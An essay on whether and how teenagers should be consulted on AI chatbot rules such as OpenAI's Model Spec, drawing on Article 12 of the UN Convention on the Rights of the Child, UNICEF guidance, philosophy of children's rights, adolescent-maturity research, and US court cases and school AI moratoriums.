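Consulting children on these rules would take some preparation, because a question like "How should AI handle self-harm?" invites vague answers. The developer could instead show teens several draft replies to the same message and explain in plain words what would trigger an alert, who would receive it and what it would reveal. A teen could then point to the sentence that would have made her close the chat, without disclosing anything about herself.

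The audience has to include someone who can change the rule, which at OpenAI means the group that approves the Model Spec. If a contractor interviewed forty teens and the approval group saw only one slide about the interviews, the teens would have had space and voice but hardly an audience.

As for influence, suppose the teens ask that the model keep talking after it gives the crisis number, and that it never alert parents. The developer might accept the first request once clinicians had checked it. It might refuse the second because an alert could save a life, but agree to tell the teen before sending one. Article 12 permits that refusal if the developer has considered the request properly and explains its decision to the teens. The developer might also give more weight to a 17-year-old's objection than to a 13-year-old's, and set different defaults for the two ages.

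### Does the right reach private developers?

Article 12 of the Convention imposes duties on "States Parties", and OpenAI is not one. A teen in Manchester who objects to a rule in the Model Spec therefore cannot sue OpenAI for breach of the Convention. The Convention can affect the company only if a government acts on it.

The Committee says governments must make sure that businesses respect children's rights. Governments should require businesses to carry out child rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a product might affect those rights, and to publish the results. They should also ensure that digital service providers "actively engage with children" when developing products. Governments must give children's views "due weight" when they make laws and policies, while the Committee asks providers for "due consideration". It does not explain this difference, which is small but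 may matter. A company could argue that it may listen to children without acting on their views, although the paragraph that asks for "due consideration" also treats engagement with children as part of designing the product.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set separate standards that apply to companies directly. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies have this responsibility wherever they operate, even if the local government neglects its own duties. Under the Principles, companies should identify the harm they might do by consulting the people they might affect, including teens if teens use their chatbot. But the Principles are not a treaty, and no court can enforce them as such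 against a company.

The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member state that has not ratified it, so it has no treaty duty to make American developers listen to children. Other governments can still act within their own markets. The Committee also asks states to protect children from businesses' activities abroad when there is a reasonable link between the state and the conduct. France could, for instance, require any company that offers a chatbot to French teens to consult some of them first. If the company then changed its rules worldwide, a teen in Ohio would benefit too, but it might just as easily change them only in France.

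Campaigners want governments to use these powers. 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) calls for mandatory standards of business conduct that include meaningful child participation. In July 2026, as governments met for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a large coalition that included Amnesty International signed 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. The signatories want companies to prove that systems affecting children are safe and respect their rights before release, and want laws that support children's participation in design. Few governments had probably imposed these duties by then, since campaigners were still asking for them.

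### What the UN's guidance asks of companies

The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*, from the UN's telecommunications agency ITU and other bodies, makes the most direct request for children's involvement in building AI models. The other signatories on 19 January 2026 included the Committee on the Rights of the Child, UNICEF, the UN human rights office and the global organisation of national parliaments, IPU (2026). The statement calls for the meaningful and safe participation of a diverse group of children in the design, development, deployment and review of AI models. A model specification shapes all four, so consulting children only after launch would not be enough.

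The signatories are firmer about other duties. Companies "shall" carry out regular audits and child rights impact assessments, which can include testing a model against the ways children use it. They should give children an easy way to report problems. AI that mimics human interaction must have safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment. OpenAI's August 2026 rules set the same standard. The signatories also list content that promotes self-harm among the harms to prevent, but say that restrictions should not keep age-appropriate information from children. A chatbot that refused to discuss self-harm at all could therefore fail to meet the statement's standards.

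The signatories do not specify whether governments or companies must organise children's participation, how many children should take part, or what should happen when a company disagrees with them. Leaving these questions open makes the clause easier to endorse, but it also means the clause would be difficult to enforce.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, now in its third version, sets ten requirements for governments and businesses. They cover regulation, safety, privacy, fairness, transparency, responsible practice, children's best interests, inclusion, skills and the wider conditions for child-centred AI. Children's participation comes under inclusion, which UNICEF describes as "of and for" children, so it means involving them as well as building products for them. UNICEF invited children, companies and officials to comment on the first draft. For the 2025 version it relied on expert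 advice, peer review and research, including a twelve-country study with children and their caregivers. Studying children is a legitimate way to learn their views, but it gives them less control over the text than commenting on a draft does.

In June 2026 UNICEF added advice on chatbots and companions in *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), including recommendations for business. UNICEF warns companies not to treat these as a checklist for complying with national law. Following them is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law in every country, and ignoring them isn't necessarily illegal.

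Outsiders can rarely tell which companies follow any of this. UNICEF's *Corporate reporting on child rights in the digital environment* (2025) reviewed 195 reports from 95 companies and found meaningful disclosures about children's rights in only 27% of them. Most of those focused on child sexual abuse material. AI companies disclosed almost nothing. Some may be doing more than they publish, but a teenager usually can't find out whether children in her country had any say in a chatbot's rules.

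### Can a right built for courts work in product design?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that Article 12 suits a software company. In a custody hearing, a judge can meet the child, assess their maturity and explain the decision to them. A product team changes a chatbot for millions of users at once, often within weeks, and cannot assess each child's maturity or tell each one the result. Most users of a general-purpose chatbot may also be adults, who could lose useful features because of a right they do not hold.

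People inside companies share some of these doubts. In July 2026 UNICEF brought together 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. *From principles to practice* (2026) summarizes the discussion without naming speakers. Participants accepted that children's views mattered, but asked whether children should take part in testing, when to consult them and what safeguards they would need. Some wondered whether companies could reduce the risks by consulting caregivers or using synthetic data instead. Participants described product managers as overwhelmed and asked for checklists, case studies and clearer standards. They also said that decisions about AI happen "in every corner of the company", which makes it hard to know whom children should talk to.

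Lundy found similar worries in schools in 2007. As Molloy summarises them, adults doubted that children could contribute, feared that giving them more control would undermine authority, and thought that compliance would take too much effort. The businesses at UNICEF's workshop seem to have worried mostly about effort and safety. Those concerns are real, but they are better reasons to plan a consultation carefully than to do without one.

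The Convention's wording also helps to answer the sceptic. Article 12 covers all matters affecting the child, and "in particular" court and administrative proceedings. The Committee has long applied it to design, and wants children to help plan health services, school curricula, playgrounds and public transport. Planners don't need to assess the maturity of every child who will use a playground. They can ask a varied group of children, change the design where the children have a point, and put up a notice explaining what they changed. A developer could do the same when it revises its model specification.

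The suggested substitutes would not satisfy Article 12, which protects a child's own views. Synthetic data only predicts what children might say. Caregivers know a great deal about their children, but the Committee warns that parents' interests can conflict with a child's, and they often will on a subject like alerts to parents. UNICEF's guidance for companies that assess a digital product's impact on children's rights, *Spotlight guidance on best practices for stakeholder engagement with children in D-CRIAs*, recognises that a company sometimes should not approach children directly. Indirect evidence may be the best available in those cases, but a company that relied on it for every decision would not be consulting children at all.

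The sceptic is right that consulting a group cannot give each child everything Article 12 promises. A panel of teens may approve a rule that is wrong for one girl who had no chance to object. But chatbot companies also make decisions about individual children. OpenAI's systems classify a user as probably under 18, alert a parent about a conversation, or deactivate an account over a violent threat. These decisions look much more like the school exclusions and disciplinary cases the Committee had in mind, and the same safeguards could apply. The company could tell the teen what it had decided and why, ask for her side, and let her complain to a person. In an emergency, it might have to alert her parents before hearing from her.

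## How much weight should a child's view carry?

Most philosophers think a child's view should count for something, though few think it should settle a question the way an adult's would. They disagree about how much it should count and why. Article 12 leaves room for this disagreement by asking only for "due weight". The reason for listening matters to developers too, because a company with better evidence of what is good for a teen could disregard her view unless the company also owes her a hearing.

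### Do rights protect choices or interests?

Philosophers have two main theories of what it is to have a right. On the *will theory*, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended, a right protects a choice. The holder can insist that someone else perform a duty or release them from it. On the *interest theory*, a right protects an interest important enough to place other people under a duty, even if the holder can't choose anything. The right to join a club fits the will theory well, and the right not to be tortured fits the interest theory.

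The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes how Neil MacCormick used children as a test case for the will theory of rights. He argued that children plainly have rights, but the will theory implies that people who cannot choose have none, so the theory must be false. A will theorist can instead accept that children have no rights, and add that adults still have duties towards them. Hart's solution was to let a representative, such as a parent, choose for the child until she can choose for herself. But the representative has to choose as the child would if she were capable, and nobody knows what someone who has never been capable would choose.

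The will theory and the interest theory treat OpenAI's ban on romantic role-play with teens differently. A 15-year-old cannot release the company from the ban, so on the will theory it gives her no right, however well it protects her. On the interest theory she could have a right to that protection, but she wouldn't automatically have a say in it, because adults can protect a child's interest without asking her.

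The choice of theory makes less difference than it seems to, though, because being heard takes less ability than deciding. A 12-year-old who could not sensibly set her own privacy rules can still choose whether to talk about them, so a will theorist could grant her a right to be heard. An interest theorist could too, if being heard matters enough to her. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what children are capable of and what follows from it.

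### Brighouse's case for a consultative voice

The distinction between a consultative and an authoritative voice comes from the political philosopher Harry Brighouse's *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003). A person's view is authoritative when others must treat it as defining her interests when making a decision. For example, someone buying a bottle of water does not have to convince the shopkeeper that she needs it. A person with an authoritative voice may still not get her way, as when a voter is on the losing side of a referendum. A consultative view, by contrast, is not a sufficient reason to act, even if nobody else's interests are at stake.

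Brighouse argues that children should have a consultative voice where their fundamental interests are at stake. He distinguishes welfare rights, such as the right to basic healthcare, from agency rights, which let people act on their own judgement. Adults have agency rights because they usually know their own interests best, and because people's lives tend to go better when they identify with their choices. Young children often lack the information and self-control to judge their interests well, and children left to make every choice could lose the chance to develop that judgement. He concedes that some 14-year-olds seem to judge politics better than many lifelong voters, but says the state needs a general rule and a precocious child only has to wait to be allowed to vote.

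Waiting until adulthood for a say helps less when the rules are written specifically for teens. A 14-year-old gets hers at 18, just as the rules stop applying to her. As a result, nobody with authority over the rules has to follow them. That isn't necessarily unfair, since everyone passes through the same stage.

Brighouse also places strict limits on adults' authority. Adults must act on an honest view of the child's interests and set aside their own. A developer would fail in this duty if it gave teens whatever they asked for, or if it overruled them to protect its revenue. He says treating children's voices as authoritative "lets adults off the hook", because finding out what a child needs is harder than finding out what she wants.

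Brighouse describes a survey in a deprived part of the United Kingdom to show what consultation can achieve. Children aged 7 to 14 ranked measures that other children had suggested. They gave high priority to safe parks, stopping bullies and controlling vicious dogs. They put "more teachers and smaller classes" last, and the list did not mention housing, unemployment or poverty. Brighouse concludes that the children were astute about their immediate needs but did not see the larger causes of their situation.

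Teens might similarly know exactly which chatbot replies sound condescending but have little idea how a company profits from long conversations. But Brighouse does not compare the children's list with one from their parents, who might also have put vicious dogs above tax policy. So although the survey is good evidence that children's views are incomplete, it is much weaker evidence that adults' views are better.

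### Why Archard and Skivenes want more than consultation

The philosopher David Archard and the political scientist Marit Skivenes agree with Brighouse that a child's view is not authoritative, but in *Balancing a Child's Best Interests and a Child's Views* they deny that its value is only consultative. They argue that a child who can express a view has a fundamental right to do so and to take part in the procedures that decide her future. In *Hearing the child* (2009), they add that her authentic voice must make a difference. They criticise child protection workers in Norway and the UK for treating children's views as merely instrumental.

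Archard (2020), in *Hearing the child's voice*, argues that a child's view has more than instrumental value. If a child does not want an operation, her doctors might listen to find out what frightens her, or whether she will struggle. But Archard thinks her view also matters because it is about her own body. It should make the doctors think again, even if they had already worked out what was best for her.

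It is hard to say what difference this extra weight makes when the adults still decide against her. Archard admits that the difference her views might make is "simply obscure" if she is not mature enough to decide for herself. Adults might give her more time to explain, or go further towards meeting her wishes. If teens objected to the reminders that steer them towards Study Mode, for instance, OpenAI could keep the reminders but show them less often. Where no compromise is possible, the child has to trust the adults when they say they took her seriously.

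Drawing on case law and empirical research, the legal scholar Aoife Daly argues in *No Weight for "Due Weight"?* that weighing children's views has prevented them from influencing decisions about their best interests. Younger children fare badly under this approach, as do those whose wishes go against what professionals usually think best. Daly would let children choose the outcome, if they want to, unless significant harm is likely. Applied to chatbots, her principle would probably let a teen choose a blunt or a chatty style, but not turn off every safeguard around self-harm.

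Archard's argument applies most directly to what he calls self-regarding matters, such as what a person eats or which medical treatment she has. Adults decide these for themselves, but have only one vote among many on whether Heathrow airport gets a third runway. A rule in a model specification is more like the runway, because it applies to millions of people. Adult users have no vote on OpenAI's Model Spec either, so denying teens the final word on its text does not treat them worse than adults. Teens do, however, have less choice than adults under the rules. A teen who cannot leave the teen version of ChatGPT does not get to decide which version to use, and that decision is much closer to a self-regarding matter.

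### Schapiro on choices that are not yet a child's own

In *What is a child?* (1999), Schapiro observes that treating someone like a child means treating her life as not quite her own to lead. People generally object to treating adults this way, even adults who choose badly. In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), she therefore argues that children's bad choices cannot justify adult authority over them. If they did, anyone with better judgement could take charge of anyone with worse judgement.

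Schapiro argues instead that children cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own. She compares childhood with severe depression. If a depressed friend decides to leave a job she normally enjoys, someone might be justified in distracting her until the feeling passes, because the decision comes from the illness and does not really represent her. Children are not ill, but Schapiro, following Kant, thinks they are still developing a settled point of view from which to accept or reject their own impulses. Adults who overrule children therefore do not wrong them as they would wrong another adult.

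Schapiro says adults have to earn their authority over a child. They must protect her interests better than she would by acting on impulse, and help her become able to govern herself. As far as possible, they must also justify restrictions by principles, even if she cannot fully grasp them yet. A chatbot that kept a teen safe by refusing requests without explanation would fall short of this standard.

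Schapiro's account fits a two-year-old arguing about pyjamas, one of her examples, better than it fits a 17-year-old who has thought for months about why she wants her chats kept private. Schapiro allows for dividing childhood further, for example between young children and adolescents, but does not do so. In *What is a child*, PLATO, an American organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, raises a related doubt about whether people develop a unified, reflective self at the ages when others stop regarding them as children.

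In 1999 Schapiro thought that children gradually gained authority over particular areas of life as their choices became their own. By 2003 she thought instead that the special nature of childhood explains why adults have authority over children, and that adults should consider how well children choose when deciding which freedoms to grant. On this later view, evidence about teens' competence should affect how adults use their authority, but it does not remove that authority.

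### Cohen's case for equal rights

Howard Cohen goes much further in his 1980 book *Equal Rights for Children*. He is one of the child liberationists, who think children should have the same rights as adults. As Schapiro explains, Cohen accepts that children deliberate less well than adults but denies that this justifies controlling them. Adults who don't understand a contract hire a lawyer, and children could likewise rely on advisers. These advisers would offer help without imposing it, just as a sighted person may offer a blind person help but not force it on him. On this view, a 14-year-old could presumably use the adult version of a chatbot, with someone available to explain the risks.

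The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for Cohen's proposal. If the child has to follow the advice, the adviser is really deciding, but if she can ignore it, she has no protection against her own mistakes. The encyclopedia adds that a child who can tell good advice from bad hardly needs an adviser. That claim is too strong, because adults often recognise good advice that they could not have worked out themselves, and a teen might too. But a teen who is hiding an eating disorder has a strong reason to ignore her adviser. Cohen's proposal is therefore more plausible for choices that a teen can easily reverse, such as the chatbot's tone, than for ones that could seriously hurt her.

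### Three reasons to listen, and a child who is wrong

A developer could have three reasons to listen to teens. Teens may know things that adults don't, the developer may owe them a hearing, and taking part may improve their judgement. These reasons usually support the same decision, but when a teen is wrong, the first no longer applies, while the other two still might.

Children's knowledge is a strong reason to ask for their views, but a weak reason to follow a view that turns out to be mistaken. Suppose a panel of teens says that a chatbot should never mention a crisis line because nobody their age would call one, but the developer has good evidence that some teens do call and that the calls help. The panel's view then counts for very little as evidence about crisis lines. The developer may still learn something else from it, such as that the usual wording sounds like a brush-off. And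 the developer could not have known which of the panel's claims were wrong before hearing them.

The developer has a duty to listen to the teens on the panel even when they are mistaken. Archard says we should respect children's views "however wrong-headed they might be because they are theirs". He doesn't mean that adults should act on those views regardless. But the panel can still demand that the developer consider its objection honestly and explain why it kept the crisis line. If the developer had to listen only to teens who were right, it would owe them no more than it owes any other reliable source.

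Children's need for practice is also a reason to listen to them even when they are wrong, since people learn from mistakes if someone explains them. Brighouse agrees that adults should regularly give children chances to practise making decisions, but says this does not give children a right to make any particular one. He also wants adults to limit the risks, which suggests starting teens on a less dangerous decision than a rule about self-harm. Some liberationists reply that adults keep children incapable by denying them rights, then use that incapacity to justify the denial. That is plausible for skills that need practice, but a developer could help teens build those skills without giving them the final decision. Teens could also practise on a school council, so their need for practice does not explain why a chatbot company in particular should listen to them.

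### What matures by 16 and what takes longer

The best-known evidence on teens' competence comes from Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. They tested 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, India, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Each site tried to recruit at least 60 people in each of seven age groups. Participants took two hours of tests individually, at home, at school or in another place they chose.

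The researchers measured two broad abilities, cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity. They assessed cognitive capacity by testing working memory, asking participants to repeat digits backwards, and counting how many words they could produce in a minute. To measure psychosocial maturity, they asked how well participants resisted peer pressure and whether they would wait for a larger reward. They also recorded how well participants learned to avoid the decks that led to losses in a card game, and how long they paused before making the first move in a puzzle.

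Across the whole sample, cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. Psychosocial maturity kept rising through the teens and into adulthood. Icenogle and colleagues call the difference a "maturity gap". The review *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (2020) describes an earlier study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30 with a matching result.

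The pattern varied by country. Cognitive capacity levelled off at around 16 everywhere except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity showed no significant age trend in Jordan or Kenya, levelled off in the 20s in the United States, and declined after the mid-20s in Colombia. All participants came from cities, and the study compared different people at different ages, so it cannot show how any one person develops. It supports the claim that reasoning usually matures before self-restraint, but does not establish a precise age at which self-restraint is complete.

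Later studies show how much teens of the same age can differ. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) followed 141 adolescents through three rounds of testing, at ages 11 to 14, 13 to 16 and 14 to 18. Its measures of self-control, risky decisions and emotional processing predicted a child's age to within about 10 months, with a correlation of 0.71. Age was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to these abilities. Boys who were further along in puberty controlled their impulses less well and took more risks than other boys their age.

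In *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* (2022), participants who were more physically mature had better working memory and faster processing than others of the same age, but verbal ability depended on age itself. A teen who looks grown up may be ahead of her classmates in some respects and behind them in others. *The mindful trajectory* (2023) found that the ability to understand one's own and other people's mental states increased from early adolescence into young adulthood. However, participants rated themselves, so some of the increase might be in confidence rather than ability.

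### Commenting on a rule and chatting at midnight

Psychologists distinguish "cold" judgement, made calmly and with time to think, from "hot" judgement, made under pressure or strong emotion. Icenogle and colleagues propose a legal age boundary for each: 16 for decisions without time pressure, emotional arousal or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions in which immaturity may distort judgement. They say developmental science should inform, but not dictate, where the law draws its lines.

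Commenting on a draft rule seems to be a calm, unhurried task. A 16-year-old can read two versions of a chatbot's reply, ask what they mean and change her mind. She may also use the chatbot after midnight, just after a break-up, when a warm reply feels like the only comfort available. A developer could reasonably give her view of the rule considerable weight and still refuse her request to break it that night. She might even want the refusal, since people often set rules for themselves in advance for times when they are upset.

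Voting is another cold task. The law professor Fishkin (2025) argues in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote* that teenagers should be allowed to vote because high school students are as able to do so as young adults. If he is right, they can probably also comment on a chatbot's rules. But voters choose among options that others have prepared, while a good comment on a safety rule may also require knowledge of how the system works. Tests of working memory don't measure that knowledge, and many adults lack it too.

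Social pressure and strong emotions can also affect teens' judgment during a consultation. Teens in a focus group may go along with the most confident person, and someone who has lived through a crisis may find the subject upsetting. The developer could reduce the pressure by sending the draft in advance and collecting written answers before any discussion. Even calm teens may misjudge what they would need in distress, so the developer would still need evidence from real conversations.

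This doesn't justify leaving out younger children. A typical 11-year-old has not reached adult levels in either ability that Icenogle and colleagues measured, so her view deserves less weight on a complicated trade-off. But she can say whether a reply frightened her, which doesn't require an adult's working memory.

### Gillick competence

English law treats some children's views as authoritative, depending on what they understand. In the 1980s Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance that let doctors give girls under 16 contraceptive advice and treatment without their parents' consent. She lost in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide on medical treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed".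 Lawyers call a child who meets this test *Gillick competent*.

According to the encyclopedia, a girl asking for contraception needs to know how it works and what could happen without it, and to appreciate what pregnancy and a baby would mean for her life. The required understanding depends on the decision, so a child can be competent to make one choice and not another. A choice may be simple but serious, such as whether to have a life-saving operation.

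Under Article 12, a child's view gains weight by degrees, whereas Gillick sets a threshold that a child must reach before she can decide for herself. The two approaches are compatible because a child below the threshold can still be consulted. A developer that only wants comments on a draft rule doesn't need to test anyone for Gillick competence. The test would matter if the developer let some teens control a safeguard themselves. For example, a 16-year-old who wanted to switch off alerts to her parents would have to understand what triggers an alert, what might happen if nobody received it, and what that could mean for her and her family.

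Testing children's competence fairly would be difficult. In a comment in *Family Law*, Yong (2025) calls it impractical for doctors to assess every child's competence before considering her wishes, and questions whether they can judge it consistently. A chatbot company would face the same problem with millions of users it never meets. A teen could also look up the expected answers, and the company might have a commercial reason to let her pass. Age limits are crude, but they are cheap and hard to manipulate once someone has established the user's age. Defenders of testing reply that wrongly denying a competent person her rights is serious enough to justify the expense.

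After Gillick, English courts also held that a competent child's refusal of treatment carries less force than her consent. The encyclopedia's objection is that someone deciding whether to have an operation faces the same issues whichever option she picks. If adults respect a child's decision only when she accepts what they recommend, her competence gives her little power. A developer could make the same mistake by calling teens thoughtful when they approve a safeguard and immature when they object.

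### When the product has shaped the preference

A chatbot may have helped to form a child's stated view, which the discussion so far has treated as her own. A teen who has spent a year talking to a warm, flattering chatbot may say that she wants chatbots to be warm and flattering. If the developer then cites her answer as a reason not to change the product, it is using an effect of its design to justify that design. Brighouse raises a similar worry about adults who ask children leading questions, which he says would "shape, rather than elicit" their answers. A product used every day could shape a child's answers far more than one badly worded survey.

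Liberationists reply that no adult is really independent of her surroundings and peers either. If outside influence disqualified a view, there would be nobody left to consult. Adults' tastes also respond to advertising, habit and the products they own, yet nobody concludes that their views don't count. Parents who use chatbots at work may have come to like them for the same reasons as their children, and the developer's staff depend on the company for their salaries.

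This shows that influence alone is not a good reason to ignore children, but their situation still differs from adults'. Most of today's adults formed many of their expectations of friendship before they could talk to a chatbot, while a 10-year-old may be forming hers partly by talking to one. Teens also find it harder to resist pressure, which might make them easier to influence, although Icenogle and colleagues tested resistance to peers, not to products. Archard thinks that adults should both respect children's views and create conditions in which those views "reflect what really matters to them". A developer does neither if it encourages users to depend on its product and then asks those users what they want.

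The worry also applies to some answers more than others. The developer should be suspicious when heavy users ask for longer conversations and a more affectionate tone, because those answers match both the users' habits and the company's commercial interests. If the same users ask for a limit on late-night chats, the product is unlikely to have taught them to want one. They may be repeating what their parents say, though, so the developer should still ask for their reasons. It could also hear from teens who have stopped using chatbots or never started, and have an independent organisation ask the questions. If teens still wanted a warm chatbot after a month without one, the developer would have better reason to believe them.

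## What authority do parents, schools and developers have?

Parents have the widest authority over a child's life, provided they use it for her good. Schools have authority over her education, mostly while she is in their care. Developers have the most control over what a chatbot says to her but the weakest moral claim to decide what is good for her. Governments set limits on all three, and in the United States the courts limit what governments may do.

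### What gives parents authority

A mother may know that her son takes jokes literally, or that his grandfather died in March and he still can't talk about it. A developer writing one rule for millions of teens doesn't know these things. The mother is also the one who has to deal with it if a chatbot upsets him at midnight. Article 18 of the Convention gives parents the primary responsibility for raising their child, with the child's best interests as their "basic concern", and requires states to help them. Article 5 protects the guidance parents give, but it protects less of that guidance as the child matures.

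These are good reasons to give a mother authority over her own son's settings, but much weaker reasons to give her authority over a rule for everyone's children, because she knows nothing about a stranger's daughter and won't have to comfort her. When a developer drafts a model specification, parents have much the same standing as teens. The developer should listen to both, but neither group has a special claim to decide what the specification says.

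Philosophers disagree about how much authority parents have over their children. In *Family Values* (2014), Brighouse and the political theorist Adam Swift defend a limited form of it. They argue that children need a close relationship with an adult who has real discretion over their upbringing, and that adults benefit from such relationships too. On their view, parents have only the rights that this relationship requires. A father can take his daughter to the mosque, because families grow close by sharing what they care about. But he has no separate right to make her adopt his values, or to buy her every advantage he can afford.

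The legal philosopher Charles Fried defended a stronger view in *Right and Wrong* (1978), that a parent's right to form a child's values is an extension of the parent's right to live by their own. The political theorist William Galston argues similarly in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that people cannot live fully by their deepest beliefs if the state stops them from raising their children by those beliefs.

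Suppose a father wants a setting that makes the chatbot answer his daughter's questions about evolution only from scripture. On Fried's view, he has a serious claim to that setting. On Brighouse and Swift's, he probably does not, since he can be close to his daughter without controlling what she reads about evolution. One objection to Fried is that the daughter is a separate person, so her father's right to run his own life doesn't include running hers. Fried's defenders can reply that someone will influence her, and that her father has a better claim to do so than an AI company. That is plausible, but having a better claim than the company doesn't show that he may keep information from a 16-year-old who has asked for it.

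### Feinberg's right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that children have some rights they cannot use yet, which he called *rights-in-trust*. A two-month-old cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so. Similarly, parents who deny a child a basic education take away choices she would have had as an adult, even if she has no opinion about it now.

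Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Eight years of schooling may prepare a child for Amish life, but stopping there makes it much harder for her to become an engineer. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, objecting that the Court was deciding the children's future without hearing most of them. He accepted the ruling for one girl, who had testified that she shared her parents' religious objection to high school, but he wanted the courts to hear the others too, since a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer".

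The father's scripture-only setting looks hard to defend on Feinberg's view, at least if his daughter has no other way to learn biology. The argument also limits what schools and developers may do. A chatbot that wrote a boy's essays from age 10 to 18 could leave him unable to write, which would rule out more careers than most parents could. Supporters of AI in schools can use the same argument, because a student who has never used these tools may also have fewer choices at 18. Feinberg's principle doesn't settle which side is right without evidence about how the tools affect students.

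The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gives up gymnastics, but if she tries everything, she may never become good at anything. A child's right to an open future is more convincing if it protects her ability to reconsider her life later, which doesn't require keeping every option open. Even then, the right doesn't give her a say as a child, because it belongs mainly to the adult she will become. A developer could invoke it to overrule a 15-year-old for the sake of the same person at 25.

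### What American courts have decided

Two Supreme Court cases suggest the limits of parents' and states' authority in the United States. *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) began when the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with LGBTQ characters to its primary-school English lessons. The board at first let parents take their children out of those lessons. When it stopped, Muslim and Christian parents sued. The Court ruled six to three that the parents were likely to win, and that in the meantime the board must notify them before using the books and excuse their children. Justice Samuel Alito, relying heavily on *Yoder*, wrote that the lessons threatened to undermine the religious beliefs the parents wanted to pass on. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that mere exposure to other people's ideas does not stop anyone from practising a religion, and that schools could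 not manage opt-outs for every objection.

A school can warn parents about a storybook because its text is fixed, but an AI tutor writes something new for each student. If religious parents objected to what a tutor might tell their son about marriage, the school could not show them the text in advance, and might have to excuse him from using the tutor at all. But *Mahmoud* concerned religious objections to public schools, so it gives secular parents much less to rely on and gives nobody a claim against OpenAI. *AI, education, and children's rights* (2025), a review in an education journal, argues that some parents already have a right to refuse AI in their child's schooling but can rarely exercise it, because a school may build the system into its curriculum.

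In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that states can protect children from harm, but have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The studies California cited showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. When California argued that the law helped parents, Scalia replied that some parents don't mind their children playing these games, and that a state's power to enforce a parent's ban doesn't let it require parental consent for whatever a child hears. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the First Amendment, as originally understood, gave nobody a right to speak to minors without going through their parents.

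A law that barred chatbots from discussing violence with teens would therefore be hard to defend in court if judges treat a chatbot's output as speech, but they may not. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death go ahead, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. *Brown* also restricts only governments, so OpenAI can still refuse to write a violent story for a teen, and a father can still take away a violent game.

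The industry's trade associations brought *Brown*, and no child was a party to the case. The associations were protecting sales as well as a principle. Minors have a right to receive speech partly because companies paid lawyers to defend it, and a company that decides to restrict what teens can read has no such reason to defend their right.

### What schools are for

Unlike a software company or a neighbour, a public school can tell a student what to read, because the community has given it the job of educating her. It also owes her a duty of care while she is there. A teacher who notices a 12-year-old confiding in a companion chatbot during maths has to step in, just as she would have to if his classmates were bullying him.

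In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann gave the best-known democratic account of who should have authority over children's education. She argued that citizens, parents and professional educators should share it and settle their disagreements through democratic politics. She rejected giving sole control to the state, to parents, or to experts who claim to be neutral about how people should live. She also set two limits on the majority's power. Under *nonrepression*, nobody may use schools to stop children from thinking critically about different ways of living. Under *nondiscrimination*, schools must educate every child who can be educated.

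Gutmann's account supports a school board that bans chatbots for a year because voters want students to write their own essays. It would not support a board that allowed a chatbot but made it refuse to explain one side of an election, since that would be repression even if most voters liked it. Her account gives students no share of this authority. Gutmann could reply that schools are still building children's capacity to take part in democracy, though a 17-year-old who will vote next year presumably has some of that capacity already.

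A school's authority also weakens when the student goes home. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with a teenager whose school had suspended her from cheerleading for a vulgar weekend post. The Court said that what students say off campus is normally their parents' responsibility. A district can block a chatbot on the laptops it hands out, but students can still open it on their own phones off campus.

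### The restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI within hours of each other. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium from preschool through eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 students. In high schools, up to 50,000 students can join one of five supervised pilots. One pilot uses Quill, a reading and writing tool, for no more than 15 minutes a week. All high school students also take two 45-minute classes on how AI works and what can go wrong with it. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade.

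The Los Angeles school district went further and blocked generative AI on its devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Until then, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's rules, as Merod (2026) reports in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*.

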